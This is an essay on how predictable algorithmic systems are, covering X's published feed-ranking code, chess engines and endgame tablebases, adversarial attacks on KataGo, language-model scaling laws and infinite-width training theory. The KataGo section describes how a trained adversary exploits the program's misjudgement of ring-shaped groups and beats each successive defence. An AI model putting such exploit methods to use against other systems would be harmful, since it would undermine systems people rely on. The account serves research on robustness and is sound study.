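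In July, Musk promised to publish X's entire codebase and to let outside reviewers check that it matches the code on X's servers, according to The News International's *Elon Musk announces plan to open-source X codebase with 'no exceptions'* (2026). X released more code on 13 August in its official GitHub repository, xai-org/x-algorithm. This release was 10 to 15 times the size of the previous one and included the scoring weights, according to Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*. X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, to keep spammers from using them to avoid detection. *What's missing* (2026), an anonymous guide to the repository, lists other gaps, including the trained weights of the Phoenix model that X uses, the advertising auction and several cutoffs that X blanked out.

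| Release | Code | Scoring weights | Trained ranking model | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Parts of the ranking system | Yes | No | No |
| January 2026 | New pipeline, with example code for Phoenix | No | No | No |
| May 2026 | Pipeline that outsiders can run | Formula without values | Small demonstration model only | None listed |
| August 2026 | Much larger release, with more filters | Yes | Not the one in use, according to *What's missing* | None reported |

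### What a reader of X's code can work out

The published pipeline first collects recent posts from accounts that the user follows and from others. It removes duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, posts from blocked or muted accounts and posts that contain muted words. Phoenix then uses the history of what the user liked, replied to and shared to estimate the probability of 15 different actions for each remaining post. The pipeline combines these into a score:

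score = Σ weight × P(action)

The program gives positive weights to actions such as liking and negative weights to actions such as blocking the author. It then lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, sorts the posts and removes any that are deleted, spam or violent.

The filters allow definite predictions. If the code works as published, a post from an account that a user has muted will not appear in that user's feed, however popular it is. This prediction requires the code and the user's list of muted accounts. xAI also designed its Phoenix model to evaluate each post independently of the other candidates, so a competing post can push yours down the list but cannot change the probabilities that Phoenix gives your post.

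Filters can also show decisions that a company has not explained to its users. Clubic's *X avertira désormais quand des gouvernements imposent la limitation de publications* describes Brazil2026ElectionFilter, which X added to the repository on 14 August. If an account has been notified to Brazil's electoral court for the 2026 elections, the filter keeps its posts out of the For You feeds of people who don't follow it. The code shows that this rule exists, but readers also need the list of accounts to know whom it affects.

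The scoring formula leaves much more undetermined. Suppose Phoenix gives one post a 10% chance of a repost and a 1% chance of a reply, and gives another post 4% and 3%. If a repost counts as 1 and a reply as w, the scores are 0.10 + 0.01w and 0.04 + 0.03w, so the second post wins if w is greater than 3. With the 2023 value of 27, the scores would be 0.37 and 0.85. Readers could not do this calculation from the January release because w was missing. They can look up w in the August release, but they still need the probabilities, which depend on the trained model and the user's history.

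Soon after the January release, people on X began to share advice based on the code, such as posting more videos or keeping to one topic. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told Engadget that they could not possibly draw those conclusions from what X had released. He also said the code gave a pretence of transparency, because nobody could really use it for an audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni of the University of Graz, who simulates social media platforms, said he could not reproduce X's recommendations because the trained model was missing. Mohsen Foroughifar of Carnegie Mellon University wanted the training data, because a model that learns from biased data may produce biased results whatever the rest of the code does.

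According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, X's 2023 formula already used predicted probabilities. Lazzaroni therefore overstates the change in arguing that the 2023 system used actual numbers of likes and shares, whereas the new one uses Grok's prediction of what a user will like. X did change how people contribute to those predictions. xAI writes that it has eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature", the opposite of Google's approach as Kim described it. Thickstun thinks this means X's own engineers understand fewer of the system's decisions.

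The later releases address only some of these objections. According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), X says outside researchers trained and ran the Phoenix scoring system before the August release. If so, the published code works, but a version of Phoenix trained on other data may rank the same posts differently. Lazzaroni's objection would still apply unless X published its trained model, and Foroughifar's would still apply unless X described or shared its training data.

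X says it publishes its code so that users can check the system for themselves. Musk said in January that the algorithm was "dumb", but that people could at least watch the company improve it and that no other social media company allowed this. When X made the August release, Keith Coleman, its head of product, said he wanted the public to be able to find out whether X is secretly limiting their reach, whether it is fair, and why they see a given post. X also invites outsiders to propose changes to the code. Coleman told TechCrunch, as quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*, that the algorithm might one day be "by the public" as well as visible to it.

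The code shows which labels can reduce a post's reach, but users also need to know whether X has applied those labels to them. X therefore introduced a page called Under the Hood, where eligible users can download a report on the labels on their accounts and posts. According to Clubic, the reports at first gave only monthly totals, and X later added details of restrictions that governments had demanded. The reports give users a small part of the system's stored state, which the code does not contain. Explaining why a user sees a given post would also require the probabilities from the model in use.

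X can also change the feed by training new models. Musk has announced a ranking model that better predicts how long people will look at a post and a retrieval model trained to find posts that people read to the end. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reports that X has not disclosed how much influence these models have compared with existing signals, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* that it is unclear whether all users have them yet. The published formula for combining probabilities could stay the same while different models supply the probabilities and choose which posts to rank.

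### Testing the feed on its users

Researchers can study a social media feed's effects without its code or trained model. X lets people choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one, which allowed Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) to run two experiments at once for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Some users switched the algorithm on and others switched it off. According to Nature Asia (2026), the study involved nearly 5,000 people. Switching the algorithm on moved users' political opinions in a conservative direction, while switching it off had almost no effect. The algorithm also showed more posts from conservatives and activists and gave less prominence to traditional news outlets.

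These results support predictions about how the feed affects groups of users, and they bear more directly on fairness than anything in the published pipeline. They do not show which post a given user will see, or whether the feed's political slant came from the scoring weights, the training data or users' behaviour. The journal received the paper in December 2024, more than a year before X published Phoenix, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment to find out whether the current feed has the same effects.

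## How can a game program's result be predictable when its moves are not?

In 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Its makers had good reason to expect it to beat almost anyone, but they could not have predicted all its moves by thinking about chess. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains that anyone who could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well by making those moves.

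This argument applies to people who rely on their own chess skill. Someone with a copy of the program and its stored data can run it to find each move, but predicting the winner requires much less.

In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky asks what it means to believe that Kasparov is better than some lesser grandmaster, when a weak player would guess the same next move for both. He answers that the belief is about how the game ends, which will probably be in one of the many positions where Kasparov has won. He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city, where the passenger cannot predict a single turn but confidently expects to arrive.

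In the preceding post of the same series, Yudkowsky imagines a chess computer that picks each move at random, using his own estimates of how likely Kasparov would be to choose each legal move in that position. His forecast for the next move is then the same against either opponent, but he expects to lose to Kasparov and beat the computer.

Suppose that in each of ten positions a weak player sees four plausible moves and cannot tell which one is good. Kasparov always plays the good move, while a computer picks one of the four at random. The weak player gives each move a probability of 1/4 against either opponent, but the computer will find all ten good moves in only about one in a million games (1 in 4^10). The weak player can know that Kasparov's moves will be good without knowing which moves they will be.

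### What the forecast assumes

Yudkowsky's passenger assumes that the friend wants to reach the airport, plans well enough and knows the city. Someone who predicts that a game program will win similarly assumes that it chooses moves to help it win, that it is good at choosing them, and that the current game resembles those in which it did well.

An observer can partly check the first assumption by reading the code to see what the search maximises, though a trained network can also acquire a goal its makers did not intend. The second assumption comes from past results. The third is the hardest to check, because nobody can list all the ways a new game might differ from earlier ones.

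Some predictions need none of these assumptions. Arbital notes that a novice who cannot imagine a chess program's next move still knows that the program won't reach out and knock over the board. This follows because the program is fixed and can only output moves.

Readers of *Belief in Intelligence* questioned whether such forecasts were special. One pointed out that we can't calculate a pinball's path either, but we know it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that the probabilities of each bounce are enough to predict this, whereas the probabilities of Kasparov's individual moves are not enough to predict his win. A third compared Kasparov to a thermostat set to 20°C, since we can predict the room's temperature without knowing the weather or when the heating will switch on. We know exactly how the thermostat chooses its actions, though, while we rely on Kasparov's track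 record to predict that he will win.

In his 1971 paper "Intentional Systems", the philosopher Daniel Dennett used chess computers to distinguish three ways of predicting a system's behaviour. From the physical stance, an observer predicts what the machine will do from the state of its circuits and the laws of physics. From the design stance, the observer relies on how the program is designed to work and assumes that nothing is broken. From the intentional stance, the observer treats the machine as a rational player with a goal and some information, and asks what the best move would be. Dennett thought that the best chess programs had become too complex for even their designers to predict from the design stance, so an opponent's best hope of predicting their moves was the intentional stance.

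An observer using the intentional stance can predict a particular move only when they can find the best move themselves. If only one legal move avoids immediate checkmate, a beginner can predict that a strong program will play it. In a complicated position, the beginner can't find the best move but can still use the stance to predict the winner. The stance requires little knowledge of the program, but it fails when the program has a flaw that a rational player would not have.

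### When the result is a theorem

For chess positions with few pieces, the forecast can be certain. An endgame tablebase is a stored table that gives the result of every such position when both sides play perfectly. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) explains that programmers build these tables by working backwards from finished games. In a version that counts half-moves (a half-move is one turn by one player), the program does the following:

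1. It lists every legal position with the chosen pieces, once with White to move and once with Black to move.
2. It marks a position "lost in 0" if the player to move is in checkmate.
3. It marks a position "won in 1" if some move leads to a position that is "lost in 0".
4. It marks a remaining position "lost in 2" if every legal move leads to a position that is "won in 1".
5. It continues in this way, one half-move further from checkmate each time, until it can add no more marks. All the remaining positions are draws.

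A capture leads to a position with fewer pieces, so the program needs the smaller tables first.

Suppose White has a king on c6 and a queen on g7, Black has only a king on c8, and it is Black's turn. (Letters are columns and numbers are rows.) The black king can move only to b8 or d8, and White then gives checkmate by moving the queen to b7 or d7, respectively. Both positions after Black's move are "won in 1", so the position before it is "lost in 2". If White's king were on c5 with White to move, moving it to c6 would reach that same "lost in 2" position, so the table lists the earlier position as "won in 3".

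A program that uses the table always wins a won position. From a position won in n half-moves, it moves to one that is lost for the opponent in n − 1. Whatever the opponent replies, the next position is won in n − 2 or fewer. The number falls each time the program's turn comes, so checkmate must come within n half-moves.

The proof uses only the algorithm and the rules of chess. To find out whether a particular position is won, an observer also has to look up its entry in the table, but doesn't need to know the moves that follow. The theorem covers only the rules that the programmers included. Some tables, for example, omit the tournament rule that lets a player claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

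The tables grow quickly with the number of pieces. There are 368,079 positions with three pieces, counting the kings, and about 26 billion with five. *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, by revoof, gives 423,836,835,667,331 for seven. The Syzygy tables took five months to compute and store the results for all of these in 18.4 terabytes, or about 0.35 bits per position. The older Lomonosov tables, which give the distance to checkmate, occupy 140 terabytes and took six months to compute on a Moscow supercomputer, according to *Pentago is a First Player Win* (2014).

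The longest forced checkmate with seven pieces takes 549 moves. *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* (2018) gives the earlier record of 545. The chess writer Tim Krabbé said that a grandmaster understands the moves in such long wins no better than someone who learned chess yesterday. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, also notes that correct endgame play can look artificial and counter-intuitive.

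If someone asks why White should make a certain move, the table shows only that the other moves take longer or don't win. That is correct but doesn't help a person in a position they haven't looked up. In some endings, people have a reason they can use. For king and rook against a lone king, for instance, *Computer-Assisted Proving of Combinatorial Conjectures Over Finite Domains* describes a strategy in which White keeps shrinking the rectangle of squares available to the black king. The strategy applies to 175,168 positions with White to move, and a person can learn it in an afternoon.

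The rules of chess and a short program determine all 18.4 terabytes, so the explanation that humans lack is not in some outside data. Many positions may have no explanation much shorter than the calculation itself, though nobody has proved this.

Programmers have solved some entire games in this way. Pentago, a game in which players place stones on a board and rotate parts of it, has about 3 × 10^15 states, and *Pentago is a First Player Win* shows that the first player can always win. In chess, solving every eight-piece position is not yet feasible. Lichess, a free chess website, has tables for only about 1.3% of these positions, but they cover about half of the eight-piece endings that occur in practice.

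### Search with a learned evaluation

A chess game starts with 32 pieces, too many for a tablebase, so a program has to play most of it without one. Deep Blue looked ahead a limited number of moves, scored each position it reached, and worked backwards from those scores. *Artificial Intelligence as Structural Estimation* (2017) describes this as a form of backward induction. Building a tablebase also involves working backwards, but from checkmates instead of estimates.

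Suppose scores run from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, and White can play X or Y. After X, Black can reach positions that the program scores at 0.6 or 0.7 for White. After Y, the scores are 0.8 or 0.9. Black will choose the lower score each time, so X is worth 0.6 and Y is worth 0.8, and the program plays Y. This rule is called minimax. If the position scored at 0.8 is actually lost for White, the program will still play Y and let Black reach it.

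The accuracy of the program's scores limits how much a move can worsen the result. Let a win count as 1, a draw as 1/2 and a loss as 0, and suppose that no score differs from the true value by more than ε. Taking the highest or lowest of several such scores never increases the largest error, so the search's value for each move is also within ε of the true value. The chosen move can be at most 2ε worse than the best one. If ε is below 1/4, the program will never turn a win into a draw or a draw into a loss.

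This guarantee follows from the search rule, but it holds only if the scores meet its condition. Nobody can check that condition for every position a strong program might meet, because that would require knowing the true values. If the search follows every reply to the end of the game and all of them lead to checkmate, the program has proved that it can win without relying on the scores.

Deep Blue's makers wrote its scoring rules largely by hand. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned its evaluation by playing against itself. Its network has two outputs for each position, an estimate of the chance of winning and a probability for each possible move. The search tree grows by one position at a time, and at each step the program follows the move a with the highest value of

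Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the average evaluation of the positions examined so far after move a, P(a) is the network's probability for a, N is the number of times the search has passed through the current position, n(a) is the number of times it has tried a, and c is a constant. Programmers call each pass a visit. When the search ends, the program normally plays the move with the most visits.

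If the search neglects a move, that move's second term keeps growing with N, so the search must eventually try every move to which the network gives a positive probability. With unlimited time it would examine the whole game, but in practice it may never reach the important move. Suppose that c is 1, and that the network gives one move a probability of 0.99 and the move's average evaluation is 0.6. Another move has a probability of 0.001, and the program assumes a value of 0.5 until it has tried it. The search will first try the second move after about 12,000 visits, so a program that stops at 4,096 will miss that move even if it wins at once.

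AlphaZero's search uses its learned state to judge positions and to decide which ones to look at. Stockfish, another leading chess program, now combines a minimax-based search with a neural network that scores positions. It also skips many moves that look unpromising, so even the guarantee for small errors does not strictly apply to it. Researchers have extracted some chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, but this does not put a limit on its errors.

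Idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. It was reasonable to hope that a program trained on millions of games against itself would come close to this, particularly since training would have exposed and corrected any weakness that was easy to find.

### How a weak player beat KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this hope on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Go players place stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture groups of stones by surrounding them. KataGo uses the same kind of search and self-play training as AlphaZero.

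The researchers trained a second program, the adversary, to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The adversary could see the output of KataGo's network for any position, but not the network's weights. In ordinary self-play, a program predicts its opponent's moves with its own network, but the adversary's search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves. The adversary started with random weights and trained against early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones. During games it could only place stones or pass.

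The first adversary beat KataGo without search in 99.9% of games, after training with 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. It got KataGo to pass too early, so the adversary could end the game while ahead under the scoring rules KataGo had trained on. The researchers then added a fixed rule that prevents KataGo from passing until passing can no longer change the result. The same adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. With this rule, an observer can predict from the code that KataGo will not lose by passing too early, whatever its network has learned.

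The team then trained a new adversary against the protected version, this time using about 14% of KataGo's training computation. The new adversary lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won 95.7% of 1,052 games against the protected KataGo with 4,096 visits per move, a setting where the researchers estimate KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million visits, which can take over an hour per move, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. With so few games, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%.

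Human amateurs beat this adversary. Its success therefore contradicts the usual way of summarising a track record, which is to give each player a single number. In the Elo rating system, a player rated D points above an opponent has an expected score of

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unprotected KataGo, also with 4,096 visits, which corresponds to a rating lead of about 620 points. KataGo is rated far above any amateur, so the adversary should easily beat amateurs, yet it loses to them. Giving each player a single rating cannot describe this cycle, in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the adversary.

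KataGo lost because its network badly misjudged the rings. It typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. While the network evaluated the game as nearly won, the search had little basis for choosing moves that defended the ring. More search helped somewhat, since it could reach the capture in more lines, but it did not remove the error.

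The researchers also compared positions that differed only in whether a single stone completed the ring or left it open. The network's internal activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few channels in layer 26 clearly differed. This helps locate the error but doesn't explain why training produced it.

Here the third assumption failed. KataGo still selected moves by their estimated chance of winning and was still far stronger than people in ordinary games, but the adversary led it into positions where its past success was a poor guide to how it would play. An observer who took the intentional stance would have expected it to save the ring, as any competent player would.

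Other sets of weights shared the weakness. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary's games and won more than 90% of games against a KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it a head start of nine stones. People have since used the method against other programs, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt. In separate work that Wang and colleagues cite, Timbers and colleagues trained an opponent that beat a copy of AlphaZero with 800 visits in 65% of games.

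But KataGo's weaknesses varied between versions, even though the learning algorithm stayed largely the same. An attack trained against one early version did not work well on later ones. So researchers could not tell from the algorithm alone which attack would work. They had to run experiments on the trained network, and success against one network was only limited evidence about the next.

### Defending against the attacks

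In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a new version of KataGo, even when that version used only 32 visits per move. This suggests that KataGo had misjudged the rings partly because they had rarely appeared in its training. But after Wang and colleagues trained their adversary further against the improved versions, it began winning again with a slightly different form of the same attack.

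*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that this happened twice more. A retrained adversary won 65% of games against a version of KataGo from December 2023. KataGo's developer added positions from the new attacks to the training data, but another adversary beat a version from May 2024 with a larger, oblong ring. The researchers found that a human could easily handle all these shapes.

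| KataGo version | Visits per move | Win rate of the adversary retrained against it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% (40 games) |
| December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |

The training did make KataGo harder to beat, as the attacks needed more computation for each gain in win rate. Wang and colleagues think that with much more training, finding a new attack might take too much computation to be practical. Even then, the trained defence would have to work on rings that were not in the training data, whereas the passing rule excludes one way of losing by construction.

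### Which predictions need a track record

Someone who knows only KataGo's code can predict that it will make legal moves and favour those its search rates highly. The prediction that it will win is based on its record, which is excellent evidence about a game against an ordinary human player but much weaker evidence about a game against an opponent who has studied its mistakes.

The basis for a prediction can also change during a game. Before Stockfish plays an amateur, we expect it to win because it has beaten far stronger players. Suppose the game comes down to seven pieces and Stockfish has access to the seven-piece tables. If the table lists the position as a win for Stockfish under the tournament's rules, and the program follows the table, it will win against any opponent, including one trained specifically to beat it.

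## Which overall properties of a trained network can be predicted from how it was trained?

Training a large language model is so expensive that its makers can usually do it only once, so they have to choose its size and the amount of training text beforehand. They rely on scaling laws, formulas that forecast a network's loss from such quantities. A language model's loss is the average of −ln p over a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 1.94 corresponds to a typical p of about 14%.

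### Forecasting the loss

To find such a formula, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models with 70 million to about 16 billion parameters. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, nearly all of them weights.) They fitted this formula to the final losses:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other five letters on the right are constants. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited text, because even a perfect predictor cannot know which word a writer will choose next. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is that from the limited amount of training text. With the published values a = 0.34 and b = 0.28, doubling the number of parameters cuts the second term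 by about 21%, and doubling the text cuts the third by about 18%.

Hoffmann and colleagues then trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The published constants give

A/N^a = 406.4 / (7 × 10^10)^0.34 ≈ 0.083

B/D^b = 410.7 / (1.4 × 10^12)^0.28 ≈ 0.163

L ≈ 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94

The same formula predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, although Gopher took about as much computation to train as Chinchilla. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on a large range of tasks, as the team had expected. This result tested the formula beyond the range of models used to fit it, since Chinchilla was about four times the size of the largest one.

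Epoch AI, a research institute, later found mistakes in the constants. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 245 of the original results from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart, dropped five outliers and fitted the formula again.

| | 2022 constants | 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|
| Floor E | 1.690 | 1.817 |
| Chinchilla's size term | 0.083 | 0.081 |
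| Chinchilla's data term | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Forecast for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Forecast for Gopher | 1.99 | 2.00 |

The forecasts barely change, but under the new constants there is much less to gain from more text. Part of the error came from rounding. The 2022 paper printed b as 0.28 instead of 0.2849, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical run. The fitting software also stopped before it reached the best constants, because the team had averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up. This second mistake explains why the paper gave an implausibly narrow range, 0.454 to 0.455, for one exponent. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

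A developer following the 2022 constants would train on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the corrected constants imply about 20. Chinchilla was trained on 20 tokens per parameter because two other methods in the same paper had produced that ratio.

### Where the constants come from

Nobody can yet derive these constants from the learning algorithm. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, write that no existing theory reliably predicts the exponents from the data and architecture in realistic settings. Hoffmann and colleagues got the constants by training smaller networks with a similar recipe, so the forecast depends on those experiments as well as on the new recipe's N and D. It doesn't require the large network's weights or random seed.

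The constants change with the training recipe. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports fits of the same formula to several collections of text. The floor E is 1.37 in one fit for Cosmopedia, a collection that a language model wrote, and 2.40 in another for RedPajama, which is mostly web pages. Even for the same text, the constants depend on which small runs are used in the fit. For Wikipedia, A came out at 4.26 million with one set of runs and 239 with another.

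Such differences can arise because very different constants may fit the same runs almost equally well. Suppose that every small run uses 20 tokens per parameter, so that D = 20N, and that a and b happen to be equal. The formula then becomes

L = E + (A + B/20^a)/N^a

The runs determine the sum in brackets but not A and B separately, so a developer cannot use them to predict what would happen with 100 tokens per parameter. Better fitting software doesn't help. The standard procedure, which *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes as still widely used, already runs the fit from 4,500 starting combinations of constants and keeps the best result.

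Researchers have also drawn different conclusions from similar experiments. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues advised developers with ten times as much computation to make the network 5.5 times as large and use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) cites later work that traced the disagreement to choices such as which parameters to count and how to tune the small models. Tuning means trying different hyperparameters, the settings people choose before training, such as the step size.

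Their own experiments suggest that hyperparameter tuning matters most. They fitted a scaling law to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested it on models with up to 268 million. They found no law when they tried only four combinations of hyperparameters at each size. With 64 they found one, but they needed 256 to make it accurate. Small models are harder to tune, as only 7.9% of combinations came close to the best result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Careful tuning therefore makes experiments on small models much more useful, though the team warns that small errors compound when extrapolating far beyond the data.

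The formula may not be the best one. *Skaling* (2026) proposes an alternative that cut the error in forecasts for larger networks by about two thirds on one large collection of runs. But it improved the most distant forecasts by only about 6%.

### From loss to performance on tasks

People who use a language model care whether it answers questions correctly, but accuracy doesn't have to improve smoothly as the loss falls. Suppose a model picks the most probable of four answers. If training raises the correct answer's probability from 10% to 40% while a wrong answer stays at 45%, the loss falls a lot but the model still gets the question wrong. A small further increase then makes the model choose the correct answer.

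Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, examined how often accuracy can be forecast from loss in practice. They took 46 tasks from an earlier study that had reported reliable scaling, and found that accuracy was close to a linear function of the loss, after a simple transformation of the loss, in 18 of them (39%). In the other 28, performance was very noisy, showed no trend, jumped suddenly, rose and fell, or got worse as the loss improved.

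The trend also depended on details that seem minor. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another with a different test setup. Changing the text used to measure the loss could reverse which of two training datasets seemed better for a task.

The 39% applies to these tasks and models, and the share could be quite different in other collections. The criterion is also strict, because a task doesn't count as predictable if its accuracy jumps along a smooth S-shaped curve. Lourie, Hu and Cho say that better methods may overcome the difficulties.

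*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) reports a more optimistic result. According to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), it found that accuracy often follows a simple power law in training computation when researchers control the conditions. The two findings are compatible because a company that keeps its data, architecture and tests fixed may get good forecasts, while an outsider who combines results from different laboratories may not.

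*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that learns to forecast a model's accuracy, without a fixed formula, from the model's test results so far and its losses on individual tokens. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard S-shaped formula. The forecast requires more than the training recipe, because the model must first be partly trained and tested.

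In the 2026 paper, Lourie and colleagues rely on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that networks trained on the same data to the same loss have about the same abilities, even if their architectures differ. If this holds generally, developers can use loss to compare two architectures without testing every task. But they would still have to measure how accuracy depends on loss, and they could not use small models to detect a jump in accuracy that occurs only at losses those models never reach.

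### When theory predicts the learned function

For one idealised kind of network, mathematicians can calculate the outcome of training without training anything. The network has to be infinitely wide, meaning that each inner layer has infinitely many units. *Neural Tangent Kernel* (2018) introduced the central idea, and Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, extended it. After training, the network's expected output for a new input x is

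K(x, X) K(X, X)^−1 y

X is the list of n training inputs, and y is the list of their correct outputs. The kernel K takes two inputs and gives a number for how strongly training on one changes the output for the other. K(x, X) is the row of n values of K for x paired with each training input. K(X, X) is the n × n table of values for every pair of training inputs, and the exponent −1 means its matrix inverse. "Expected" means averaged over the random initial weights.

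The kernel follows from the rule for gradient descent. Let f(x) be the network's output for x, and let the loss be half the squared error. A step on a training input x′ with correct output y′ changes each weight w by

η × (y′ − f(x′)) × ∂f(x′)/∂w

These changes to the weights together change the output for x by about

η × (y′ − f(x′)) × K(x, x′)

where K(x, x′) is the sum of ∂f(x)/∂w × ∂f(x′)/∂w over all the weights. In an ordinary network, K changes as the weights change, which makes the outcome hard to calculate. As a network gets wider, each weight has to move less, and in the limit K stays fixed throughout training. It also stops depending on the random initial weights, so we can calculate it from the architecture alone. The errors then shrink in a regular way, much as in the earlier example with a single weight, and a formula gives the end point.

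Suppose the training set has one picture of a cat, with correct output 1, and one of a dog, with correct output −1. Let K be 1 for each picture paired with itself and 0.5 for the two together. A new picture has a K of 0.8 with the cat and 0.5 with the dog. Then K(x, X) K(X, X)^−1 is about (0.733, 0.133), and the expected output is

0.733 × 1 + 0.133 × (−1) = 0.6

The network leans towards "cat". If someone had mislabelled the dog as a cat, the output would have been about 0.87.

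An observer can compute this answer without inspecting any trained weights. But the formula contains every training example, and changing one label can change the output, so the observer still needs the whole data set, as the description-length argument would suggest. With a million examples, the table K(X, X) has 10^12 entries. The prediction uses the training recipe except for the order of the data and the random seed. Lee and colleagues also derived how widely the outputs vary between seeds. To predict the output for one particular seed, an observer would need the untrained network's outputs for x and for the training inputs as well.

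The result is exact only if the network is infinitely wide, the loss is squared error, the training steps are small enough, and training continues until the network fits its data. But Lee and colleagues found that it closely matched networks of practical size, including a common type of image classifier. In one of their experiments, the relative change in the first and last layers' weights shrank with the square root of the width, so training would change these weights about a tenth as much in a network 100 times wider.

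The limit does not account for the learning of new features. Features are the intermediate quantities that a network's inner units compute, such as the quotation-mark signals in OpenAI's small code models. If the inner units' responses barely change, the network can only use the random features it started with.

Simon and colleagues show the difference by training a network of 200 hidden units to imitate one with three. When they multiplied the network's output by 30, the loss fell but the weights hardly changed. When they multiplied it by 0.1, the weights grew and lined up with those of the three target units. The architecture was otherwise the same, so this multiplier determined whether the network learned features. Because the kernel theory doesn't account for feature learning, it often overestimates how many examples a real network needs.

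### Towards a general theory of training

Simon and 13 colleagues argue that a broader theory, which they call learning mechanics, is emerging. They compare it to the physics that predicts the air pressure in an office. They think the main obstacle is complexity rather than opacity, by which they mean hidden information, because researchers can record every weight at every step. In the sense used here, complexity alone can make a network opaque.

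One of their best examples concerns sharpness, which measures how steeply the loss curves around the current weights. Take a single weight w with loss s·w²/2, where s is the sharpness. The slope is s·w, so each step of gradient descent gives

w ← (1 − η·s) × w

If the sharpness s is greater than 2/η, where η is the step size, each step overshoots zero and leaves the weight further from it than before. In real networks trained on the whole data set at every step, the sharpness typically rises to about 2/η and stays there. With a step size of 0.02, for example, we can expect a sharpness of about 100.

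This prediction about the learned state relies on one number in the learning algorithm and on experiments that established the pattern. Theorists can partly explain the pattern. Once the sharpness passes 2/η, the weights begin to swing back and forth, and the swings push them towards regions where the loss curves less. Nobody has an equally good explanation of why the sharpness rises in the first place. We also can't work out from the sharpness which task the network has learned.

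Theorists have also made progress on feature learning. Dividing the last layer's weights by the width instead of by its square root gives a different infinite-width limit, in which the features do change. The equations for this limit describe how the whole population of units develops. *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks* (2025) proposes similar equations for networks with infinitely many layers, where the theory has been less complete. According to Simon and colleagues, there are at least two limits of this kind, and it isn't yet clear which matters more for real networks.

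Researchers can also work out mathematically how deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear functions, change during training, given simplifying assumptions about the data and initial weights. These networks learn the strongest patterns in the data first. Ordinary networks often behave similarly, learning simple functions before complicated ones. But each solvable case covers only part of what happens in a real network, and Simon and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has combined these cases into one framework.

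### Changing only the random seed

A forecast that ignores the random seed is useful only if the seed has little effect on the quantity being predicted. This is often true of loss. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that the loss of a model with 300 million parameters had a standard deviation of about 0.008 across five runs with different seeds. Changing only the initial weights or only the order of the data produced almost as much variation as changing both.

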